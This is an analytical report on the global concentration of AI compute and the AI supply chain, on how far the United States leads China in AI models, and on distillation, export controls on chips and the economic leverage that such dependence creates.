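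Raw counts of data centres are a much less useful measure of AI computing power. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, counts 5,427 data centres of all kinds in the United States, 529 in Germany and 449 in China. The count gives a small server hall the same weight as a campus with hundreds of thousands of AI chips, so Germany ranks above China even though it doesn't have more AI compute.

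AI compute is less concentrated among the companies that use it than among those that own it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. The rest probably went to smaller developers, open-weight models and other kinds of AI, including the systems that choose what people see on social media.

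OpenAI rents computing power mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents it mainly from Amazon and Google. Anthropic has also agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. A developer can depend on a direct competitor for its chips. Google owns far more computing power than OpenAI uses, but it rents much of it to customers and needs some of the rest for its own products. Epoch isn't sure that Google's AI lab, Google DeepMind, had more computing power than OpenAI.

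Computing power may quickly become more concentrated among a few users. As an illustration, Epoch supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world's total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Their compute couldn't keep growing faster than the world's total for long after that, so the example is a reason to expect the two companies to become more important, not a forecast that they will use all the world's compute.

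### Compute that the counts miss

Chinese companies rent many chips abroad, often legally. If a Chinese developer trains a model in Johor, Malaysia, counts by location include that compute in Malaysia's total. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips made up about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026, but a third of the compute that could train the most advanced models, because rented chips are usually in larger clusters. That third was roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, about as much as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

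The one-fifth estimate is very uncertain. It comes from a new model, and about a week earlier ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* had put the share of rented compute at two-fifths. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, about 1 million of it rented abroad, according to ServerNews, a Russian technology site. That is also roughly a fifth, which makes the lower estimate more plausible.

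The American restrictions of November 2026 on such rentals could make a chip's location an even worse guide to who uses it. As first issued, they don't cover data centres inside the United States, though ChinaTalk expects officials to clarify this point. If Chinese developers moved their work from Johor to Virginia, the American share of computing power by location would rise, even though the chips would still serve Chinese users.

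Smuggling has the opposite effect, putting chips in China that official records may place elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, excluding rented compute. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. Some of the evidence comes from mismatched trade statistics. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in exports to China. The mismatch is consistent with smuggling, but it doesn't show what was in the shipments.

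Other Chinese clusters may be missing from the counts. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), the American central bank, treat figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds, because researchers can verify only some of the clusters and China publishes little about its computing infrastructure. Epoch had to estimate Horinger's capacity partly from satellite images and the site's cooling equipment. Coverage is incomplete outside China too, as the 60-odd data centres in Epoch's list had only about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute.

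ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two attempts to get around these problems in April 2026. One researcher counted the chips that China had bought, made, smuggled and rented. Another inferred the total from the compute needed to train and run China's models. Working separately, both arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk is confident in the figure only to within an order of magnitude, so the true amount could be several times higher or lower.

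Even an accurate count of H100-equivalents measures only peak speed, which chips with too little memory or poor software may rarely reach. Huawei's chips may therefore be less useful in practice than their rating suggests. Sales figures also exceed working capacity, because data centres take weeks or months to install new chips. If the delay is three months, only about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running by then.

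Shares also go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the compute sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so recent purchases soon outweigh older ones. A country that received 78% of new chips for several years would end up with close to 78% of the total, whatever its starting share.

These errors make China's exact share uncertain, but computing power is probably still highly concentrated by country. If the missing compute raised China's share in the worked example from 15% to 25% and lowered America's from 75% to 65%, the HHI would still be 65² + 25² + 20 = 4,870. The top of Epoch's range for smuggled chips, 1.6 million H100-equivalents, is only about 8% of the compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025, which is less than the 10-point shift assumed here.

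### Investment and capital spending

The gap in private investment is wider still. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, cites AI Index figures of $285.9 billion for the United States and $12.4 billion for China in 2025, a ratio of 23 to 1. These figures leave out China's government guidance funds. If all $138 billion of the new national fund that Chan described went to AI in a single year, China's total would be about $150 billion, a little over half the American total. The fund has other targets and will presumably spend its money over many years, so the real gap is between that and 23 to 1.

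Capital spending on things like buildings and chips gives a better idea of how much compute companies are adding. According to Heffernan, Goldman Sachs expected Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to spend about $764 billion in 2026, roughly 7.5 times the $102 billion it expected from Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. The Chinese list leaves out Huawei, and American companies build some of their data centres abroad, so the figures are better for comparing companies than countries.

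Adding private investment to capital spending would count some money twice. For example, an investor may give a developer a billion dollars, which the developer pays to a cloud company to spend on chips. The first payment counts as private investment and the last as capital spending, so the total would be two billion dollars for one billion dollars' worth of chips.

### Who makes the models?

In 2025, American organisations released 50 of the models that the AI Index considers notable, Chinese organisations released 30 and South Korean ones 5. OpenAI made 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. Companies produced more than 90% of the total. The AI Index relies on a list that Epoch compiles by hand, choosing models for reasons such as record performance, historical importance or many citations, so it doesn't count all the world's models.

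Another selection from Epoch's data, by Akimitsu, puts China first, with 79 of the 164 frontier models in 2025, compared with 68 for the United States. The two counts presumably differ because they use different criteria for choosing models, since a broader list will include more releases that were good but not the best. Neither count adjusts for quality, so a minor update can count as much as the year's most capable model.

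Akimitsu's developer-level HHI for these models was only about 490 in 2025. The country-level HHI rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, but the 2026 figure covers just 23 models released by July. The shares for 2025, the last full year, give a country-level HHI of about 4,000, which is more than twice the antitrust threshold.

Measuring concentration by how much people use each model gives another different result. Akimitsu uses data from OpenRouter, a service through which software developers can send requests to models from many companies. In July 2026, no company had more than 19% of use on OpenRouter, and the firm-level HHI was 1,149. Chinese models had 66% of use and American models 33%, which makes the country-level HHI about 5,450. As in the worked example, concentration is much higher by country than by firm, but here both figures come from a single dataset and China has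 the larger share.

OpenRouter covers only a small part of the market, however, and leaves out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly. Cheap open-weight models can also handle many requests without bringing in much money. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. So Chinese models may be very popular with some developers while most of the income goes to American companies.

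### Further up the supply chain

Akimitsu's main finding is that concentration rises along the supply chain from finished AI models back to the machines and materials behind them. The figures below are as of July 2026. The country column is calculated from the study's shares, except for gallium, which Akimitsu measures directly by country.

| Layer | HHI by firm | HHI by country | Main holders |
|---|---|---|---|
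| Use of frontier models | about 1,150 | about 5,450 | China 66%, United States 33% |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | at least 3,970 | United States (three companies with 63%) |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | about 6,600 | South Korea (SK Hynix, Samsung), United States (Micron) |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | at least 8,100 | Taiwan (TSMC, 90%) |
| Leading-edge lithography | about 10,000 | about 10,000 | Netherlands (ASML, 100%) |
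| Gallium production | no figure | 9,804 | China (99%) |

Companies cannot easily switch suppliers for several steps in making AI chips, because few or no alternatives exist. High-bandwidth memory supplies data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it working. Advanced packaging joins this memory to the processor, and lithography machines print the processor's tiny circuits. Some chips also need the metal gallium. TSMC makes almost all leading AI chips, and Taiwan as a whole has 92% of the capacity for making the most advanced processors.

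The study's headline figures exaggerate how steeply concentration rises, because they compare firms at the start of the table with countries at the end, and a country usually has a larger share than any one of its firms. If every layer is measured by country, cloud computing and model use already score between roughly 4,000 and 5,500, well above the threshold of 1,800. Concentration still rises to 8,000 or more for packaging, lithography and gallium, but this is much gentler than the headline rise from 1,150 to 10,000.

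The memory market is more concentrated by country than by firm. SK Hynix, the leading firm, has about 57% of the market, and the HHI of 4,174 implies that Samsung and Micron have roughly 21 or 22% each. South Korea, home to SK Hynix and Samsung, therefore has nearly four-fifths of the market.

The United States is strongest in chip design. One American firm, Nvidia, supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models, according to Akimitsu. Stanford HAI estimates that Nvidia's chips made up about two-thirds of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that most of the rest came from chips designed by Google and Amazon. The two-thirds figure is probably a better guide to Nvidia's importance, because Google and Amazon can use their own chips instead of buying Nvidia's. Both are also American, so counting their chips lowers Nvidia's share but not that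 of the United States.

China's strength is in materials. It processes 90% of the world's rare earths and 93% of its graphite. It refines 79% of the cobalt, although it has only 1.3% of known reserves and the Democratic Republic of the Congo mines most of the ore. For every mineral with reported reserves that Akimitsu examined, production is more concentrated than reserves, and refining is more concentrated still where figures exist. China's position therefore depends more on its processing capacity than on its mineral reserves.

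Other countries could build refineries too, but new ones would have to compete with cheap Chinese supplies. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped producing gallium when Chinese producers undercut them. Producing gallium doesn't require a new mine, because refineries can recover it while processing ores for aluminium and zinc. According to one assessment Akimitsu cites, existing ore streams could yield five times as much gallium as the world now produces, if refineries had the equipment to extract it.

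## How far ahead does this concentration put the United States?

In late 2026, most estimates put the best Chinese models six to nine months behind the best American ones. That is a modest lead for a country with at least ten times as much AI compute as China. The lead is modest partly because each further improvement takes several times as much compute as the last, and partly because Chinese developers learn from American models and use American chips.

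### How compute becomes a lead

A developer with more chips can train a larger model, or train one for longer. It can also test more ideas on small models before committing to an expensive training run, and serve more customers, whose payments it can use to buy more chips.

Compute attracts researchers too. Qian notes that Chinese labs struggle to recruit people who work in the United States, partly because a chip shortage limits their experiments. Chinese labs also pay roughly an eighth as much. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff.

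These advantages depend more on how much compute a single developer can use than on a country's total. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts DeepSeek's share of the world's advanced compute at barely 1%, and argues that China could catch up or even lead if it concentrated its chips better than the United States does. If China pooled nearly all its chips, it might give one developer about as much compute as OpenAI had at the end of 2025, but its other companies would have almost none left to run their products.

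### Why the measures disagree

The smallest published gap comes from the AI Index, which found that the best American model was 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese model in March 2026. This figure uses scores from Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. According to The Next Web (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and ByteDance's best model had 1,464.

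The percentage means very little, because the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, the gap would fall to 1.6% without any votes changing. The 39-point difference is the meaningful figure. On this kind of scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so a 39-point lead means that voters should prefer the American model about 56% of the time. That lead is narrow, and it reflects only which of two answers voters prefer. People comparing two answers may not notice which model would do better on a software project that takes all day.

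The gap is clearer on difficult tests, many of which Epoch AI combines in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Since 2023, every model at the top of the index has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

Numbers like these measure how long ago the best American model was as good as the best Chinese one is now. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* contrasts this backward-looking gap with a forward-looking one, the time China will need to reach today's American level. The two can differ a lot if China's supply of chips changes. The backward-looking gap also changes abruptly, because developers release models only every few weeks or months. It is widest just before a major Chinese release and can shrink by several months on the day of the release.

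The estimated gap also depends on the tests used. In April 2026 CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tested only hacking skills, found that V4 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed like leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*. Through most of 2025 the gap on those tests had been six to ten months.

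Almost all these measures compare models that the public can use. American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the American lead for this reason. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu, made the same point when he warned that the gap may be widening.

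### Kimi K3

A single Chinese model can sharply change impressions of the US lead. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and it beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). In Arena's text ranking, it finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and it cost 40% less. Axios' headline, *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), expressed a common reaction.

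A week later UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testers, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They had K3 attack a simulated company network in which a full break-in takes 32 steps. On average K3 reached step 17, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven.

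In another test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. The most serious kind of attack lets the attacker run any code on the victim's machine. K3 never achieved this, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The testers called their results preliminary, and the results don't cover K3's writing or mathematics.

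The blogger thezvi estimated in *On Kimi K3* that K3 was, overall, at least four months behind the frontier and probably six. Its preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch's index was exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open model. Its size explains many of its gains, and Moonshot can't often repeat such an increase.

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked Moonshot's K3 third in the world in July. By mid-September it was ninth, according to the Associated Press's *As the World Debates the Risks of AI, China Closes the Technology* (2026). It fell because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX had released better models. One company can hold several places in the ranking, so a fall of six places doesn't mean that six more companies had overtaken Moonshot.

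In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the same company's index and Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Part of that 18-point gap exists because the index added tests on which Chinese models do relatively badly. The change in the gap looks smaller when measured in months. Epoch put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and Tom's Hardware wrote that newer American releases and tighter restrictions could stretch the gap to nine.

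Trump's claim in September that the United States leads by at least a year therefore overstates the lead in publicly available models. Epoch's index has shown a gap that wide at times since 2023, but the average is seven months. ChinaTalk's adjustment for unreleased models raises that only to nine months. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, estimated the lead at six to nine months.

### How the advantage leaks

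Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, gets the most attention. American developers now spend more than half their compute on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares a Chinese model trained on the results to a student with a tutor. It gives the example of DeepSeek, which trained a small model on 800,000 answers from its own best model. The small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

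The practice has grown quickly. In February 2026 Anthropic complained of 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of them, mostly on coding. In September Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. Alibaba accounted for 151 million exchanges, mostly on software engineering and other long tasks.

People who build models disagree about how much distillation helps. Beren, who works at a company that also distils, says in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) that developers mostly use distilled data to give a model a starting point, and that the big improvements then come from their own reinforcement learning. Chan agrees that distillation can improve a model only so far and points to original research by Chinese labs. The Institute for Progress (IFP) thinks distillation lets Chinese companies skip much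 of the expensive reinforcement learning. Both accounts could be partly right, because a model that starts with copied skills succeeds more often during reinforcement learning and so needs less compute to improve.

In September, the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation. The Chinese government called the accusations unfounded, said that many AI companies use the technique, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had told the Americans that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but promised nothing specific.

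Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and government documents for The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. It found that Chinese companies and universities widely train models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation, and that Beijing encourages this to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. These findings support Beijing's claim that distillation is ordinary, and show that Chinese developers rely on American models. The review doesn't establish whether those developers used fraudulent accounts, and the evidence that they did comes mainly from Anthropic and the American agencies.

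Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese report that he thought ByteDance could keep closing the gap with Claude by copying it, but was unlikely to overtake it that way.

American companies have begun to counter distillation by hiding their models' full reasoning and blocking suspicious users. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. OpenAI's own testers used to recover hidden reasoning 54% of the time and now succeed less than 1%. But Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. A company also can't hide the code its model writes for a paying customer. In ChinaTalk's view, Chinese labs have copied most in coding and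 are closest to the Americans there.

Followers would save money even without distillation, because they already know what works. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* mentions a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. American labs pay high prices for new practice tasks for reinforcement learning, which suppliers often sell to others for much less a few months later. Methods also spread through published papers, open-weight models and researchers who change jobs. Moonshot's Yang Zhilin and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, returned to China from the United States.

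Theft could be worse than any of these. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that hackers and insiders could give Chinese companies models, secret methods and training data, and that efforts against distillation shouldn't take resources away from countering these threats. IFP says AI companies can't currently stop a well-equipped state from stealing a finished model.

China also gets AI chips and compute from abroad. IFP estimates that the United States has a 50- to 100-fold advantage over China in producing AI compute, but only a tenfold advantage in the compute each can use. It attributes the difference to approved sales, smuggling, foreign factories that may make chips for Chinese front companies, and rented compute. The White House says that Moonshot trained K3 on Nvidia's best chips in Thailand. China's government disputes this, and Moonshot hasn't responded, according to The Straits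 Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026).

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025, where they had rented about 300 servers. Sending their training data over the internet could have taken months, so they carried it on hard drives, packed 15 to a suitcase.

### What is sixteen times the compute worth?

The Institute for Progress, in an estimate described by ChinaTalk, tries to separate the effects of compute and copying. It starts from the finding that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how models have improved with compute in the past, that should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. It estimates that Chinese labs make up about 6.5 of those months through distillation, leaving a gap of 6.5 months,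 close to what Epoch measures.

If each doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time, the calculation is simple. Sixteen is four doublings, so a doubling is worth 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months. For a compute ratio R, the lead in months without any copying is

L = 3.25 × log₂ R.

Recovering 6.5 months is then like gaining two doublings, or four times as many chips, which is also how 80,000 Hours describes the value of distillation. The formula gives the following leads for other ratios:

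| American compute advantage | Doublings | Lead without copying |
|---|---|---|
| 7 times | 2.8 | 9 months |
| 10 times | 3.3 | 11 months |
| 16 times | 4 | 13 months |
| 50 times | 5.6 | 18 months |
| 100 times | 6.6 | 22 months |

So even if the true compute ratio is eight instead of 16, the lead shrinks by only about three months. The table also suggests that chip leakage reduces the lead at least as much as distillation does. Going from a 50-fold advantage in production to a tenfold advantage in use shortens the lead by between seven and eight months.

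IFP's own report on managing automated AI research instead puts the compute advantage at ten times and the current lead at about eight months. The American AI industry estimates that stopping distillation would add roughly seven months. That makes a lead of about 15 months without distillation, whereas the formula gives 11 for a tenfold advantage. Each doubling of compute would then be worth about 4.5 months instead of 3.25. The industry has an interest in a high estimate, since it wants the government's help against distillation, but the difference also shows that 13 months is a rough figure.

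The estimate could be wrong if extra compute stops improving models as it has before, or if one country's labs use it better than the other's. DeepSeek is known for its efficiency, but Epoch's Anson Ho doubts that labs with little compute find better methods faster than labs with a lot, which can run more experiments. The estimate also assumes that China's chips stay divided among many companies. If Beijing gave one developer four times as many chips, the lead would shrink by 6.5 months under the formula.

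The estimate of how many months distillation recovers may be the weakest part. It relies on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1, in which small models learned from a larger one. The gain may be smaller for a model that is already close to the frontier. The estimate also leaves out other ways of copying a leader, so ChinaTalk suspects that copying of all kinds recovers more than 6.5 months. That is hard to reconcile with its own estimate that the true lead is about nine months when unreleased models are included. If compute alone explains a 13-month lead, copying has recovered only about four months. Either copying helps less than the Institute for Progress thinks, or American labs have other advantages, such as better researchers and data, that would put them more than 13 months ahead without copying.

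Finally, months are an inconsistent measure of a lead, because AI progresses further in a month when it improves faster. If progress in both countries became twice as fast, the 13 months would become 6.5 without any change in the compute ratio. A lead of six months in 2027 could therefore matter more than a lead of nine months did in 2024.

The crackdown on distillation in autumn 2026 may provide a better test. If distillation recovers half the gap and the new defences hold, the lead should grow towards a year over the next few releases. Zhipu has reportedly already delayed models because it lost access to advanced chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly struggling because American models hide their reasoning. But the US government restricted rented compute at about the same time, so it will be difficult to tell which measure caused any growth in the lead.

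### Will electricity, talent or data close the gap?

China's electricity supply is already far larger than America's and is growing fast. The country added more than 430 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity in 2025. As Qian argues, cheap power helps China run less efficient chips but can't replace the advanced ones it lacks. China's own chip production is unlikely to fill the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips.

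IFP is more worried because it looks further ahead. American data centres used 4 to 5% of the country's electricity in 2024 and could need 9 to 17% by 2030, while a new transmission line takes about ten years to plan and build. Electricity could therefore slow the growth of American compute towards the end of the decade, even if it doesn't help China. For the next year or two, Qian's argument is stronger.

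Qian's best evidence on talent is that few of the Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in 2019 had left by 2025. Researchers of Chinese origin also made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States that year. But the low rate of departures covers only people who had already moved to America, so it can't show whether younger graduates still want to go. More than half the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and 80,000 Hours reports that more and more of them stay there to work. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* warns that the Trump administration could waste the American lead by pushing Chinese researchers out. A change in migration would probably take years to affect the best models, but its effects could last much longer than an advantage in chips.

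The case for a Chinese advantage in data is weaker. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, and companies such as Tencent, which owns WeChat, keep their users' posts from rivals. Labs in both countries therefore begin training on much the same, mostly Western, internet data. This first stage of training has also become less important. Qian cites an estimate that it used 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute in early 2024 and would use 7% by late 2026, with the share for later stages rising from 5% to 55%. Those later stages need expert answers and practice tasks, and China's industry for producing them is young.

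Beren replies that China has plenty of experts who could write such material, and that its labs copy American models because copying is cheaper. If so, ending distillation would raise Chinese labs' costs more than it would limit what they could eventually build. It should also hurt independent labs such as Moonshot more than ByteDance. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* points out that labs inside large technology companies can train on data from those companies' other products, a source independent labs lack.

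### Is China ahead in using AI?

Ding's work on diffusion suggests that China could gain more from AI than the United States, even with worse models, if it used them more widely. It is hard to find out which country uses AI more. The policy researcher Lennart Heim told TIME that "the best metrics are the numbers we don't have".

The figures usually cited in China's favour are about machines. China is installing industrial robots at nearly nine times the American rate, according to Futurism (2026). That is a real strength in manufacturing, but China has far more factories to put robots in, and a robot that welds car doors doesn't need to run anything like a frontier model. The installation rate is also weak evidence of how many offices, hospitals or schools use AI.

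Chatbot user figures show American companies ahead. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, and ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week. But ChatGPT's users live all over the world, so its popularity doesn't show that Americans use AI more than Chinese people do. A fair comparison would require surveying people and businesses in both countries with the same questions about how often they use AI and for what. The existing surveys contradict each other.

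Wider use could also lead to better models, because customers bring in money for chips and their requests show developers where a model fails. So far China has gained less from this than the number of people using its models might suggest, because its companies give many of their best models away. When a foreign business downloads a Chinese model and runs it on its own computers, the developer may receive neither payment nor data.

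## What power over other states does the concentration give?

The United States could have significant power over other countries even with a lead of only six to nine months, because a supplier's power depends on how badly its customers would fare without it, as well as on how good its product is. A ministry that has built its work around an American model could be in serious trouble if it lost access overnight, even if another country offered one nearly as good.

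### How dependence becomes leverage

In 1945 the economist Albert Hirschman explained how trade can give one state power over another, using Nazi Germany's trade with its neighbours as an example. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026), an article by the economists Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger, recounts his argument. Hirschman argued that voluntary trade can be politically harmful even though both sides gain from it, because one side may gain much more. Suppose a small country sells half its exports to a large neighbour, and those goods make up 2% of the neighbour's imports. Ending the trade would ruin many of the small country's exporters but barely inconvenience the large country, which can therefore ask for favours for continuing it. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) began as Hirschman's way of measuring such dependence between countries.

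The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman extended the idea in 2019 to networks in which most traffic passes through a few hubs. In Akimitsu's summary, a government with authority over a hub can shut an adversary out, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, and gather information from what flows through, which they call the panopticon effect. In finance, the United States has cut Russian banks off from SWIFT, the main messaging system for international payments, and pressed the bank HSBC to disclose transactions linked to Huawei. AI has similar hubs. A company that runs its models in its own data centres can see what customers ask, which is how Anthropic could count the messages that it says Chinese firms collected.

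*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton et al., 2026) models such threats mathematically. In the model, a threatened country compares complying and keeping its supplies with refusing and doing without them. If its industries would earn 100 with American chips and 94 without, it will reject any demand that costs more than 6. The supplier's power is the gap between the two outcomes. The supplier can widen the gap by making its own product more attractive or the alternatives worse. It can also threaten to withhold several things at once, such as chips, cloud services and loans.

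### Why the last few per cent matter most

The gap grows much faster than the supplier's market share. How fast depends on the elasticity of substitution, e, which measures how readily buyers switch. If one supplier's price rises by 1% relative to another's, buyers reduce their purchases from it by e% relative to the other. In the standard version with a constant elasticity, the cost of a basket of supplies is

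P = (a₁p₁^(1−e) + a₂p₂^(1−e) + …)^(1/(1−e)),

where the p's are prices and the a's reflect how useful each supplier's product is. Each supplier's share of spending equals its share of the sum in brackets. If a supplier with share s withdraws, only 1 − s of the sum remains, so the cost is multiplied by

(1 − s)^(−1/(e−1)).

With e = 3, losing a supplier with half the market multiplies the cost by 1.4, losing one with 90% by 3.2, and losing one with 99% by 10. The calculation holds the other suppliers' prices fixed, so the cost rises only because buyers must rely on products that suit them less well.

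These multiples are very sensitive to e. Clayton and colleagues use a value of 6 for goods in general. With that value, losing 90% of supply multiplies the cost by 1.6. For financial services, which are hard to replace, they use 1.78, and the same loss multiplies the cost by 19. They don't estimate e for AI chips or models.

Their own measure of power rises less steeply than the basic formula, because it is logarithmic and allows buyers to switch to home-made products. For a single sector it is

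Power = [β/(1−β)] × Ω × [1/(h−1)] × −ln(1 − D + D(1−s)^((h−1)/(e−1))).

Here Ω is the share of all spending that goes to the sector, D is the share of that spending that goes abroad, and s is the share of foreign supply that the threatening power controls. The ease of switching between home and foreign products is h, and β measures returns to scale. The paper sets h at half of e and β at 0.8. The example is a country whose producers spend 2% of their budgets on AI compute and buy 90% of it abroad, with e at 3 and h at 1.5. The last column gives the result as a percentage of the producers' profits.

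| Share of foreign supply lost | Cost multiple, basic formula | Lost profits, fuller measure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 | 2.4% |
| 80% | 2.2 | 5.5% |
| 90% | 3.2 | 7.7% |
| 99% | 10 | 14.2% |

If an alternative supplier raises its share from 1% to 10%, the threatened loss falls by almost half. Raising it from 40% to 50% reduces the loss by less than one percentage point. Clayton and colleagues conclude that an alternative with a tenth of the market is enough for a medium-sized economy to withstand much of the pressure. In this example, reducing the dominant supplier's share from 95% to 85% removes about a third of its leverage, so most of it remains.

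The paper's real-world example is Russia, which expanded its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones after Western countries imposed sanctions over Crimea in 2014. The paper suggests this helps explain why the much harsher sanctions of 2022 had a somewhat muted effect. High oil and gas revenues also helped Russia withstand the sanctions, so the example doesn't show how much the payment systems achieved alone.

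The formula fits AI chips less well in one respect. It assumes that the remaining suppliers can sell a small country as much as it wants at the old price. Huawei's output is far smaller than Nvidia's, so it may have no chips to spare. A small country might still find enough, but if many countries lost American chips at once, most of them would not.

### Chips against rare earths

The US government has reversed its policy on chip exports several times since the start of 2025. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which introduced worldwide licensing for advanced chips and sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). In September it introduced the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions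 on blacklisted companies to any firm they owned at least half of. It suspended that rule for a year after trade talks with China, as Swanson reported in *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025). It later loosened the controls further by letting Nvidia sell the H200 in China.

In November 2026 the administration tightened export controls by restricting remote access to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) notes that demand for such rentals had helped to make Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand some of the world's largest importers of AI chips. The new rule requires a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or certain other countries.

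The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that limit at about 750 H100s. This is less than 1% of the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger, so the rule covers almost any cluster that could train a large model. It can also cover chips installed earlier if their owner starts renting them to Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

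The rule also gives Washington a way to watch the market for compute, an example of the panopticon effect. Exporters must keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers, including who ultimately owns them. American officials could use those records to learn who rents advanced chips around the world.

The legal basis for the US restriction on remote access to advanced AI chips may be weak. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had earlier advised that renting out computing power did not count as an export. The department had also supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, which suggests it doubted that its existing powers covered it.

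China's best counter-threat is to restrict mineral exports. It has required licences for exports of gallium and germanium since 2023. In December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States, which many saw as retaliation for new American chip controls. It restricted exports of seven rare earths in April 2025, after Trump announced his tariffs, and of more that October. In 2024 China mined 60% of the rare earths used in magnets and refined 91% of them, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026).

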